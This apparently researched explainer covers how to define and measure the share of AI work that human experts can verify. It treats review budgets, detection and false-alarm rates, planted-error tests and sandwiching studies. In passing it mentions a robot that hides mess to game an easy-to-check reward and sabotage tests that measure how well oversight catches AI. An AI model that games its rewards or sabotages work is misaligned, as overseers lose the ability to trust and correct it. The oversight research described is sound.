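# How much AI work can experts still verify? Measuring the share and how it changes

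## What does it mean to say that an expert can verify an AI output?

Verifying a piece of AI work, such as a computer program, proof, legal brief or research result, means establishing, to a stated reliability, whether it is correct and does what someone asked for. Editors, auditors and code reviewers have long done this for work by other people. AI systems now produce such work faster than trained people can read it, and some of it is at the limit of those people's knowledge, so researchers have begun to ask how much of it experts can still check. No organization publishes an agreed figure, partly because people use the phrase "human review" to cover several different facts.

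Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, sends an engineer a 3,000-line change to a payments program. The automated tests pass. The engineer has one hour to accept the change or send it back.

The engineer probably couldn't verify the change in that time by reading it. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account of an older study at Cisco, recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour, so this change would take at least six hours. The passing tests help, but less than one might hope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025.

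Being able to verify an output is different from actually checking it. The engineer might read for the full hour or click "approve" after a glance at the title, and the company's log would show the same approval. Checking is also different from reaching the right verdict, because whether the code contains a serious fault does not depend on what the engineer did.

One of these facts can easily hold without the others. An engineer who approves a sound change without reading it has reached the right verdict but verified nothing. A colleague with a free day could have verified the change, but nobody asked. And an engineer who has enough time and the right training, and who fully intends to be careful, can still miss a fault.

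Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, make a similar distinction for AI companies' own research. They define oversight capacity as the expertise, labour and tools that a company could use for oversight, and oversight achieved as what it does with them. Cost or negligence can leave capacity unused. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight it gets. The verifiable share and the reviewed share likewise separate what could be checked from what was. The verifiable share is the fraction of AI outputs that qualified reviewers could verify within a stated budget of time and money, and the reviewed share is the fraction that a qualified person examined. Neither fraction measures how often the reviewers were right.

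Confusing the share of AI outputs that people review with the share they can verify does practical harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They point out that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can detect them. A rule that every AI output must carry a human signature can raise the share recorded as reviewed to 100% without changing the share that can be verified.

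### Correctness and understanding

If an AI system reports that 8,633 equals 89 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the system found the answer. Similarly, a proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof in a precise logical language. When it accepts a proof, mathematicians know that the theorem holds but may be unable to explain why. Conversely, an engineer can understand a design well enough to sketch it on a whiteboard and still overlook the line of code that charges a customer twice.

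Verification, as defined above, covers only correctness, which some researchers think is too little. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if AI systems could check their own work perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose audits, similar to a thesis defence, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it without help from an AI. The auditors would expect a thorough grasp of the design and of how the implementation behaves, but no account of why the model behaves as it does beyond what the industry in general understands.

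"Meaningless" seems too strong for the factorisation, where multiplying the factors is enough to check the answer. It fits the payments program much better. No available test covers everything the program might do, so the engineer has to understand the code to find out whether it is right. Someone will also have to understand it to repair it when it breaks.

### The terms for judging a reviewer

A qualified reviewer is someone with the training normally required to approve the same work when a human does it. For the payments change, that is an engineer whom the team already trusts to approve colleagues' changes to that program. The review budget is the expert time or money available for the check, here one hour. Ground truth is the correct verdict, known independently of the reviewer. A researcher who plants a fault in a change before giving it to the reviewer has ground truth for that fault.

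Two rates describe how well a reviewer does against ground truth. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 changes, 20 of them faulty. If the reviewer flags 14 of the 20, the detection rate is 70%. If the same reviewer also rejects 8 of the 80 sound changes, the false alarm rate is 10%. Of the 78 changes the reviewer accepts, 6 are faulty, or one in thirteen, compared with one in five if the reviewer had accepted everything unread.

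A detection rate means little by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, build this into their objective for filtering AI-generated answers to scientific problems. They put a ceiling on the false alarm rate and, under that ceiling, reject as much invalid work as possible, so that scarce experts read fewer bad candidates without losing many of the rare good ones. (They count valid work as the positive case, so the detection rate appears in their paper as the "true negative rate".)

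Real reviewers do raise false alarms, but these are hard to count. METR also gave its maintainers 47 changes that humans had written and the projects had already merged, without revealing where they came from. The maintainers accepted only about 68%. The remaining 32% is an unreliable measure of false alarms, because the maintainers rated these human changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, and METR attributes part of the disagreement to subjective judgment at the last step. When the standard is partly a matter of taste, there is no fully settled right answer against which to check a reviewer's decision.

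### Too much work, or work that is too hard

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons why work escapes checking. An agent may act faster than a person can review, or it may operate outside the reviewer's expertise. On speed, the software researcher Martin Monperrus says that an AI system drafts fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one.

A rough way to tell whether volume or difficulty is the obstacle is to ask whether more reviewers with the same training would help. If the 3,000 lines are ordinary code, six more engineers can divide them up and finish in the hour. If the change relies on a new encryption scheme that nobody on the team can assess, six more engineers with the same training won't help. But the team might be able to check the scheme after a month of study, so "too hard" usually means too hard for these reviewers in the time they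 have.

Volume also makes a single output harder to verify. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a document with two false claims and a reviewer who checks five claims at random, passing the document if all five hold up. The reviewer passes it 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. If a reader initially gives a document a 50% chance of being reliable, a pass raises that chance to about 82% with 10 claims but only 53% with 80. This result assumes that the number of errors stays at two as the document grows. If a fifth of the claims are false at every length, a pass still raises the chance to about 76% at 80 claims. A fixed amount of checking therefore loses most of its usefulness on long documents with few errors, which are what one would expect a good AI system to write.

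Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Their evidence comes from AI development, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. This evidence may not apply to fields where AI produces less work and the work is more difficult. The two problems also worsen each other. Chan and colleagues note that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that they need to notice errors. Work that was hard to check only because there was so much of it would then also become hard to understand.

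AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the problem with the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, trainers would reward the robot for whatever a user would approve after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect every training run for that long, so trainers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess. The paper framed the problem as how to make good use of a "limited oversight budget". *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) put more emphasis on difficulty, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It also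 described a way to study the problem before such systems exist. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that has more relevant knowledge than they do, and experts, who take no part until the end, judge whether they succeeded. This design works only for tasks on which experts can still supply the ground truth.

### When checking costs less than producing

The gap between finding factors and checking them is much wider for numbers larger than 8,633. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the factors is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Similarly, someone solving a sudoku may try hundreds of possibilities, while someone checking the solution only has to look at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

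Checking an output sometimes takes as much work as producing it, or more. Jason Wei gives several examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years.

How easily an expert can verify an output depends heavily on the form of the claim. One multiplication is enough to check a proposed factorization of a number. The claim that a program never charges a customer twice is harder to verify because it covers every possible input, and a thousand passing tests leave the other inputs untested. Checking is easy again when someone alleges a specific fault. Finding an input that causes a double charge may take days, but running the program on that input takes a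 moment. A reviewer can also reject work that is needlessly hard to follow and ask for a clearer version, which saves effort unless the flaw is in code that looks clear.

A long causal argument has no such shortcut. Suppose an AI system writes a report arguing that a change in school funding raised adult earnings twenty years later. The reviewer has to examine each link and the data behind it, and look for rival explanations that the report leaves out. A reviewer who judges each of ten links correctly 95% of the time, independently, judges all ten correctly only about 60% of the time. A forecast can't be checked against the outcome until the date arrives. Until then, a reviewer can examine only the reasoning, which may mean redoing much of the forecaster's work.

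Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of test cases for a program. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, and if the agent that wrote the payments change also wrote its tests, it may have misread the request the same way in both. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) adds that people must still spend effort specifying what they want, even where a machine can check the answer perfectly. The paper places frontier research and product strategy in the hardest category because the work is new and has no automatic check, so people must both specify and verify it.

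### Who wants the figure

Organisations that use AI for professional work want to know how much of it they can release without an expert reading it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a procedure in which experts grade the system's answers on pilot tasks, and the organisation uses those grades to set a rule for which later answers can go out unreviewed. Reviewing every answer would use up the time the AI saved, but releasing answers unreviewed risks letting errors through. Buyers comparing systems face a similar choice, so *READY or Not* (2026) reports reliability together with the oversight burden and operating cost of a particular pairing of people and AI. The pairing matters because an agent that looks dependable when a senior engineer has an afternoon to review its work may not when a junior engineer has ten minutes.

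Software developers have to decide how much AI-written work to accept. A policy proposal for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, asks newcomers to keep their first contributions below 150 added lines, not counting tests, because large contributions take a lot of effort to review and AI tools tend to produce them. According to Chan and colleagues, the companies building the most advanced models have to judge whether human review is keeping pace or needs more investment. Under the scheme of Bodkin and colleagues, auditors would use the evidence to stop work, and a team that cannot explain a contribution would pause its development until it can.

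Regulators have a legal reason to ask how much AI work experts can verify, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the Act is vague about how much the overseers must understand these systems. A regulator deciding whether to require a minimum level of human involvement needs the reviewed share to see whether companies comply, and the verifiable share to see whether the people they appoint could do the job.

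## How can the verifiable share be defined as a number?

The fullest attempt at a definition so far is in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which models an economy where AI agents do more and more of the work and people have to decide which results to rely on. The paper represents every task in the economy as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The verifiable share is the fraction of the line where an AI agent can do the task for less than a person would charge and a person can check the result at a price somebody will pay.

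### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

In the model, the cost of automating a task is:

*complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)*

Complexity is roughly the number of things an agent would have to measure to get the task right. Knowledge includes both published knowledge and a firm's private data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. A task counts as cheap enough to automate once the cost is below the wage a person would earn for doing it.

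The cost of verifying the result is:

*wage × feedback delay ÷ experience*

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the true outcome. A compiler reports errors in code within milliseconds, while someone who invests in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the decision was sound. Experience reduces the cost of verification because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. A task is cheap enough to verify if this cost is below the verification budget, B, the most that anyone is willing to pay for the check.

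Suppose an AI agent adds a new kind of refund to the payments program. An engineer on $100 an hour would need an hour to write it, and the agent does it for $30, so the task is cheap enough to automate. If the refunds are wrong, customers will complain within a working day, so the feedback delay is eight hours. The model has no unit for experience, so let a score of 10 mean that the engineer can tell whether the refunds are right in a tenth of the feedback delay. Verification then costs $100 × 8 ÷ 10, or $80. If the company will pay up to $150 for verification, the task counts towards the verifiable share.

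Suppose the agent changes a quarterly tax calculation instead, and nobody would notice a mistake until the end of the quarter, about 500 working hours later. The code may be just as short, but verification now costs $5,000. An engineer with twice the experience and the same wage would reduce that to $2,500. If that engineer earned three times as much, the cost would rise to $7,500. Catalini and colleagues warn that this "verification cost disease" may occur at the top of a profession, where pay can rise faster than the time that experience saves.

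### From single tasks to a share

The two tests sort tasks into four zones. The table uses an invented economy with ten kinds of task, all of equal size.

| | Cheap enough to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap enough to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 3 | Runaway Risk Zone: 3 |
| **Too costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 2 | Pure Tacit Zone: 2 |

AI can cheaply do six of the ten kinds of work, people can afford to check five, and three of the ten meet both conditions. The verifiable share is therefore 30%.

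Catalini and colleagues also define a "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks AI can cheaply do minus the share people can afford to check. Here it is 60% minus 50%, or 10 percentage points. The gap is a poor measure of risk because 30% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to use AI and nobody can afford to check it. The gap is smaller than that because it also subtracts the two kinds of task that people can check but AI can't cheaply do. If people could also check the two kinds in the Pure Tacit Zone, the gap would fall to minus 10 points, but the amount of risky work would stay the same. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the risk comes from the Runaway Risk Zone. They still use the gap as an approximate measure because they expect AI's reach to grow faster than affordable checking, a prediction that needs its own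 evidence.

The denominator of the verifiable share is also inconsistent. The formula divides by all the tasks in the economy, which gives 30%. But when Catalini and colleagues estimate how much unchecked labour AI agents perform, they treat the share as a fraction of the work that AI does. In the invented economy, that is three kinds out of six, or 50%. Applying the 30% to AI's work would wrongly suggest that 70% of that work can't be checked, when the right figure is 50%. The two versions agree only if AI can do every task. To measure how much AI work experts can verify, the denominator has to be AI work.

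### Where the formula falls short

The formula counts kinds of task but has no term for how many outputs each kind produces. If the agent that wrote 1,000 payment changes last month writes 10,000 this month, the cost of verifying each one stays the same, and so does the verifiable share, even though the company has the same engineers to check them. Catalini and colleagues do recognise in their discussion that volume matters. They expect experts to fall back on sampling, and say that beyond some point extra AI work lowers the share that is effectively verified.

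Other researchers start from the volume of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the simplest condition, which is that the number of outputs multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. If an institution breaks this condition month after month, its review becomes nominal. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, expresses the same idea as a fraction. Suppose automatic tools can do 20% of the checking, and reviewers have half the hours they would need for the rest. The share that can be checked is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. If the volume of work doubles with the same number of reviewers, the share falls to 40%. Gan points out that the formula doesn't account for how many errors the unchecked work contains or how reviewers divide their attention. It also assumes that every output of a given kind takes the same time to check.

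Catalini and colleagues' treatment of delay is harder to accept. They argue that the burden of approving an AI's work includes more than the time spent reading it, because the person who approves it is answerable for any error until it comes to light. A partner at a venture capital firm might read an investment memo in an afternoon and be responsible for the decision for a decade. This makes sense as a theory of what an insurer would charge, but it works less well as a measure of what experts can check. A structural engineer can check a bridge's load calculations in a few days, even though a weak bridge may stand for forty years before it fails. Using forty years in the formula would make those calculations look impractical to verify.

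The delay could instead be defined as the time until anyone finds out, by any reliable method, whether the output has faults, with the engineer's review counting as one such method. The paper seems to use a definition like this, since it treats mathematical proofs as easy to verify and says that better monitoring and audit records would shorten the delay. But then the delay is nearly the same as the review time, which the formula was meant to predict. The formula also doesn't include the size of an output, so a 30-line change and a 3,000-line change count as equally hard to verify if their faults would surface equally soon.

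It also treats verification as all or nothing. Under a $150 budget, a task that costs $149 to check counts in full, and one that costs $151 doesn't count at all. In practice, checking can be more or less thorough. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models it as an effort between 0 and 1, where a little effort catches the obvious errors and more effort means recalculating results independently or consulting a specialist. In one of its example cost curves, going from no effort to half effort adds 0.625 units, and going from half to full adds another 0.875. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), which builds on the work of Catalini, Hui and Wu, models academic peer review and separates the depth of a review from the reviewer time it takes. A broad project can take more hours than a narrow one even when the referee examines it less deeply. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent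 offices that when a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. The examiners still review every application, so a yes-or-no measure would miss the decline.

Nobody has estimated the verifiable share in this sense. Doing so would require a list of tasks with a feedback delay and a budget for each, plus a unit of experience that works in both tax law and oncology. The closest existing list is probably Gan's, which scores all 19,265 task statements in O*NET, a US database of occupations, by whether they consist of producing work or judging it. In an audit of 200 tasks, the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of four human coders. But the scores only describe what jobs contain, and a job that consists largely of judging may involve judgments that require few resources or prohibitively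 many.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), which tests AI tools on workflows for regulated firms, measures a similar-sounding quantity called "verification burden". This is the share of output that a human must still inspect, assuming the reviewer starts with the answers the tool is least confident about. It measures how much checking the work requires, so a firm could have a low burden and still have no one able to do that checking.

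An estimate of the verifiable share in one field would not carry over to others. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini called software "special" because it has the fastest feedback and the densest automated tests. A share calculated for code would therefore tend to be too high for most other professional work.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track the oversight gap, which depends partly on oversight demand, the amount of oversight the work needs. Demand rises if AI systems make more errors, if they produce more code and experiments, or if each decision has larger consequences. It falls if AI systems become more reliable than the people they replace. The gap can therefore widen even if reviewers work as hard and as well as before.

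They define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. This standard is stricter than that of Catalini and colleagues, who hold that people can safely use an agent they don't understand as long as they can verify its output.

The oversight gap doesn't yield a percentage either. Oversight costs money and slows research, and people disagree about how much is worth having, so Chan and colleagues choose to track changes in the demand for oversight rather than define its absolute level. A company could use their framework to find out that its gap had grown since last year, but not that 30% of the necessary oversight was missing.

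Two of their fourteen proposed metrics come closest to measuring how much checking goes on. Metric 8 measures how researchers spend their time. AI-based software on a researcher's computer would sort what is on the screen into activities such as writing code, directing an AI assistant or reviewing AI output, and the company would report the average and median share of time spent on each. This would show how much effort goes into oversight. The authors rate the metric as moderately feasible, with employees' privacy as one of the main obstacles.

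They acknowledge its weaknesses. Time spent on a task is a poor measure of how well someone did it. Screen data can't show how hard a researcher is concentrating or record an hour of thought on the way home. The hours of people with different skills can't simply be added together. The split can also shift merely because the company has changed its priorities. An increase in reviewing time from five hours a week to ten might mean that researchers have become more careful, that the AI's work has become harder to follow, or that there is twice as much of it.

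Metric 9 measures outcomes. A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each item, it would record whether and how a human reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects found, with their severity and date of discovery. It would then report the proportion of defective outputs at each level of review. If that proportion rises while the level of review stays the same, the AI's work needs more oversight than it used to.

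This metric is more informative than a time sheet but harder to collect. Chan and colleagues say it requires the most effort of the metrics they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect. That is fairly simple for code, but reasonable people disagree about the flaws in a scientific paper, which may not emerge until long after publication. Much work is partly human and partly AI, so the company needs a way to label which is which. Companies can also mean different things by "reviewed", from a quick glance to a detailed audit. Finally, a company only knows about the defects that its tests, reviews and monitoring have found, and these checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes.

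Comparing defect rates between levels of review can also make close review look harmful. Suppose a company knows of defects in 12 of 100 closely reviewed changes and in 5 of 100 that somebody only glanced at. Close review probably didn't make the code worse. The reviewers may have found defects that remain hidden in the other group, and the team may have sent its riskiest changes for close review. The company can reduce the first problem by recording when each defect was found and excluding those found during the review itself. To deal with the difference in risk, it would have to choose changes for close review at random.

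Chan and colleagues also propose an experiment, Metric 3, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a test environment and counts how often the company's oversight systems catch the attempt. The result is a measured detection rate, but it covers only deliberate sabotage and combines what people and software catch.

### A definition that someone could measure

A usable definition has to state the standard reviewers must meet and the resources they have. For example, the verifiable share can be defined as the share of AI outputs on which qualified reviewers reach a stated detection rate and false alarm rate within a stated budget. A company might choose 90% detection, 10% false alarms and one hour of an engineer's time per change.

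Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a similar approach to organisations that want to know whether their staff could still catch errors if an automated checker failed. The organisation specifies the kind of error it cares about and sets a target detection rate at a given false alarm rate. It then tests its reviewers on new cases for which independent judges have established the correct verdict, or on sound work with planted errors. Gan and Gan model detection but not speed, and they say a time limit must be added when a late answer would be useless.

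Their simulation shows how much the detection rate depends on the false alarms an organisation will accept. Reviewers of the same ability catch 50% of errors if the organisation accepts 5% false alarms and 79% if it accepts 20%, because they become more suspicious.

A detection rate has to be measured over a group of outputs, because any single output may have no faults to detect. An organisation therefore has to sort its outputs into classes, such as small bug fixes and new features, and test reviewers on a sample from each class. If the reviewers meet the standard, every output in that class counts as verifiable. Each class needs to be fairly uniform, or good results on a majority of easy outputs will hide poor results on the hard ones. *The Checking Problem* gives an example of this effect in producing work rather than checking it. One AI model was right 93% of the time across all the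 workflows tested, but only 32% of the time when reconciling accounts.

The tests also have to be large. Suppose reviewers really catch half of all errors at a 5% false alarm rate. By the approximation that Gan and Gan use, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could plausibly put their catch rate at that false alarm rate anywhere between about 31% and 69%. Using 400 sound cases narrows the range to roughly 38% to 62%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarms, which are rare. But few organisations will want to put their best engineers through 500 test cases for every class of work.

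The time budget can apply to each output or to a whole batch. A limit per output shows which work is too hard to check in the time allowed, regardless of how much work there is. With a limit on total hours, the verifiable share also depends on the volume of work.

### Weighting decides the answer

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 1,000 outputs in a month. Of these, 900 are small and would each have taken a person one hour to write. The other 100 are large and would each have taken 40 hours. Tests have shown that engineers can check the outputs to the company's standard if they spend 10 minutes on a small one and 8 hours on a large one. With a limit of 8 hours per output, the verifiable share is 100%, because the engineers can check every output within the limit.

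But checking everything would take 950 hours, and the company has 200. If the engineers start with the small outputs, they finish all 900 in 150 hours and have time for 6 large ones. That covers 906 of the 1,000 outputs, so the company could truthfully report that it can check 91% of them. It could also truthfully report 23% if it measured by hours of human work, because the whole month's output represents 4,900 hours and the part the engineers can check represents 1,140.

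The count is also easy to change without doing anything useful. If the agents delivered each large output as 40 one-hour pieces, and checking the pieces took as long in total as before, there would be 4,900 outputs and the engineers could check 1,150 of them. The share by count would drop from 91% to 23%, although the work and the engineers were the same. Splitting outputs this way doesn't affect the share weighted by labour. But labour weighting requires someone to estimate how long a person would have taken, which becomes guesswork for work that people no longer do. Labour weighting also gives a lot of weight to long, routine material where an error might hardly matter.

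For safety decisions, it is better to weight each output by the harm it could do if it were faulty. Suppose a large output could do 100 times as much damage as a small one. Checking the small outputs first would then cover only 14% of the possible harm. The engineers would cover more by spending all their time on large outputs, even though they could check only 25 of them.

| How the engineers spend 200 hours | Outputs checked | Share by count | Share by labour | Share by possible harm |
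|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small outputs first | 900 small, 6 large | 91% | 23% | 14% |
| Large outputs only | 25 large | 2.5% | 20% | 23% |
| Same fraction of each | 189 small, 21 large | 21% | 21% | 21% |

A large output takes 48 times as long to check as a small one, so when outputs are weighted by harm, engineers should check the large ones first if each could do more than 48 times the damage of a small one. If the engineers check the same fraction of each kind, the weighting makes no difference, and the share is the hours they have divided by the hours they need, which is 21% here. Gan's formula gives the same figure if it uses the average checking time and assumes no automatic checks. Because the share is meant to define what experts could verify, it should use the checking order that gives the highest figure for the chosen weight. For this month, that figure is 91% by count and 23% by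 either labour or harm.

The share also depends on the detection standard. If the company accepted 70% detection, and engineers could reach that on a large output in 3 hours, they would have time for 16 large outputs after finishing the small ones. The share by labour would rise from 23% to 31%, but the engineers would miss more faults. If a company published its share at two or three standards, readers could see this trade-off.

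Harm is the hardest of the three weights to estimate, and larger outputs aren't always more harmful. One of the 900 small outputs might be a single line that changes who can authorise a transfer. If that line could do as much damage as the other 999 outputs combined, reviewing it for ten minutes would cover half the month's possible harm. The result also depends on whose losses count. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to pay for expert checking where the law makes them liable for failures, as in healthcare or finance, and to skimp on it where the damage is spread thinly across other people. A company that weighted outputs by its own possible losses could honestly report a high verifiable share even if most of the possible harm to its customers came from unchecked outputs.

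## How can the share be measured when reviewers make mistakes and the right answer is unknown?

A company that defines its verifiable share by a detection rate and a false alarm rate must know which outputs are faulty to measure either one. It doesn't know this for everyday AI output, which is why the output needs review. Researchers therefore test reviewers on cases with a known correct verdict, or use the reviewers' imperfect verdicts to estimate what they missed.

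### Planting errors in sound work

The most direct test is to put known errors into good work and count how many the reviewers find. An engineer could insert one fault into each of 50 changes to the payments program, mix them with unaltered changes, and send them all to colleagues for review as usual. A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault, because someone who rejects a change over its variable names may not have noticed that it charges a customer twice.

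Most recent studies of this kind test AI reviewers, but a test of people would face the same difficulties. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too basic to distinguish better models from worse ones. Litvak then made subtler errors, many of them by deleting something the paper needed, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the new errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

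The detection rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses, and this is the method's main flaw. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how often each category occurs in real papers. Artificial errors can also be too easy to spot. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters read 50 contradictions that an AI had inserted into papers and judged that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences, a mismatch that could alert a reviewer.

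Some planted errors turn out to be harmless, which makes reviewers' detection rate look lower than it is. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used AI to make small changes to 1,858 experiment designs from machine learning papers, each meant to stop the experiment from supporting its intended claim. People with graduate training in the field checked a sample, and the paper estimated from their judgments that 86% of the cases were valid. In most of the invalid cases, the checkers agreed that the method had changed but not that it had become clearly worse. Among the hardest cases in the sample, which all three of the strongest AI models got wrong, only 66% were valid. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, and 14 of the 30 they miss are harmless, they have caught 70 of 86 real errors, so their detection rate is 81% rather than 70%.

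The form of the test also affects measured accuracy. Ebadian and colleagues mostly showed models the original and the altered design side by side. When the models scored one design at a time, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points. A reviewer of AI work rarely has a correct version for comparison, so a realistic test shouldn't supply one.

Planting errors shows how many of them a reviewer catches, but not how many of the reviewer's other comments are false alarms, because the original work may already contain errors. GPT-5.5 at its ordinary setting caught 66 of the errors Litvak planted while making 704 comments, and Litvak did not assess whether the other comments were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured the two rates separately. It planted 90 errors in 15 papers to test how many its AI checker detected, then had people examine the issues the checker flagged in 60 published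 papers.

### Hiding tasks with known answers

A company can also mix finished tasks with known correct results into its reviewers' normal work. If it includes both sound and faulty cases, it can measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they raise false alarms. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) tried this on a small scale with a chatbot as the reviewer. The chatbot received one verified set of chemistry results and five versions with deliberate errors. It caught three of the five at first, and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what. It also raised speculative concerns about the sound results, though it still calculated the yield correctly. The pilot included only one sound case, so it could not estimate a false alarm rate.

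The teaching assistant's remark shows why the answers, and preferably the test itself, need to stay hidden. Ebadian and colleagues found a similar effect in models, which were better at choosing the sound design from a pair when told that one of the two contained a flaw. Human reviewers who know they are being tested may also look harder than they do during routine work.

Even a hidden test needs tasks with settled answers, and these tend to be tasks that experts could already check. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers can judge work at the limit of their knowledge.

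### Waiting for outcomes and comparing experts

Sometimes the right answer becomes known later. A company can record its reviewers' verdicts, wait for customers or automated monitoring to find faults, and check which ones the reviewers missed. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such measures, including Chan and colleagues' defect tracking, are lagging indicators. By the time enough faults have been found, the company may be using a different model. This method also reveals few of the reviewers' false alarms, because nobody used the outputs they rejected.

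A recorded outcome can be wrong. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, studied website experiments in which a business shows visitors one of two page designs and records which brings more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin's team, at a company that sells AI predictions of such results, recalculated the statistics for 336 experiments with a declared winner. In 148 of them (44%), the difference between the designs was too small to rule out chance. A reviewer who disagreed with one of those declared winners may have been right.

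Instead of waiting to learn the right answer, a company could ask several experts to judge the same output independently and treat their agreement as the answer. This is quick, but experts with similar training often make the same mistakes. Dooskin's team asked 15 experts to predict the winners of website experiments. The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their predictions matched the real results about as often as expected by chance, with a kappa of about 0. The team calculated that the 15 opinions were worth about 1.8 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated opinions, 15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.53), gives the same figure.

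Expert agreement is probably better evidence that an answer is right for a proof or a tax calculation than for a prediction of what shoppers will do, which is harder to reason through. But agreement alone can't show how much better, because experts also agree when they all make the same mistake.

### Comparing less expert reviewers with experts

Bowman and colleagues described a design for studying scalable oversight called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts work with an AI that knows more than they do, and experts judge the results. The name refers to the AI's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. If the experts find failures, the researchers revise the method and start again, hoping to find one that works the first time without expert correction.

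In the first experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with multiple-choice tests that had answer keys. One test used specialised exam questions. The other asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words and allowed five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. Participants who could chat with an AI model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone. The researchers excluded one of the five participants from each test because that person already knew or could do too much for the model to be the more capable partner. Without help, the two excluded participants scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions, compared with 57% and 49% for the others.

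*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a 2026 study, applies the design to a more open-ended task. Users without software expertise guide a model as it writes a document, and an expert who was not involved judges how well the document matches what the users wanted.

High scores in a sandwiching experiment don't necessarily mean that people can spot an AI's errors. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the exam data from the first experiment. Participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. This suggests that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the participants know. In a later study by the same researchers, participants who researched a model's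 answers online grew more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Anyone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will score 75%. A sandwiching study that aims to measure verification should therefore report how often participants reject the model's wrong answers, separately from their overall score.

To estimate the share of AI-written code that junior engineers can verify, a company could have them review it and use senior engineers' verdicts as ground truth. Applying the result to work too hard for the senior engineers requires assuming that they would struggle with it in much the same way as juniors struggle with today's code.

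### Why accuracy misleads when faults are rare

Accuracy can rank a reviewer who reads nothing above a careful one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty. An engineer who approves all 1,000 unread is right 98% of the time. A careful colleague who catches 14 of the 20 faulty changes but wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 sound ones is right only 94.5% of the time.

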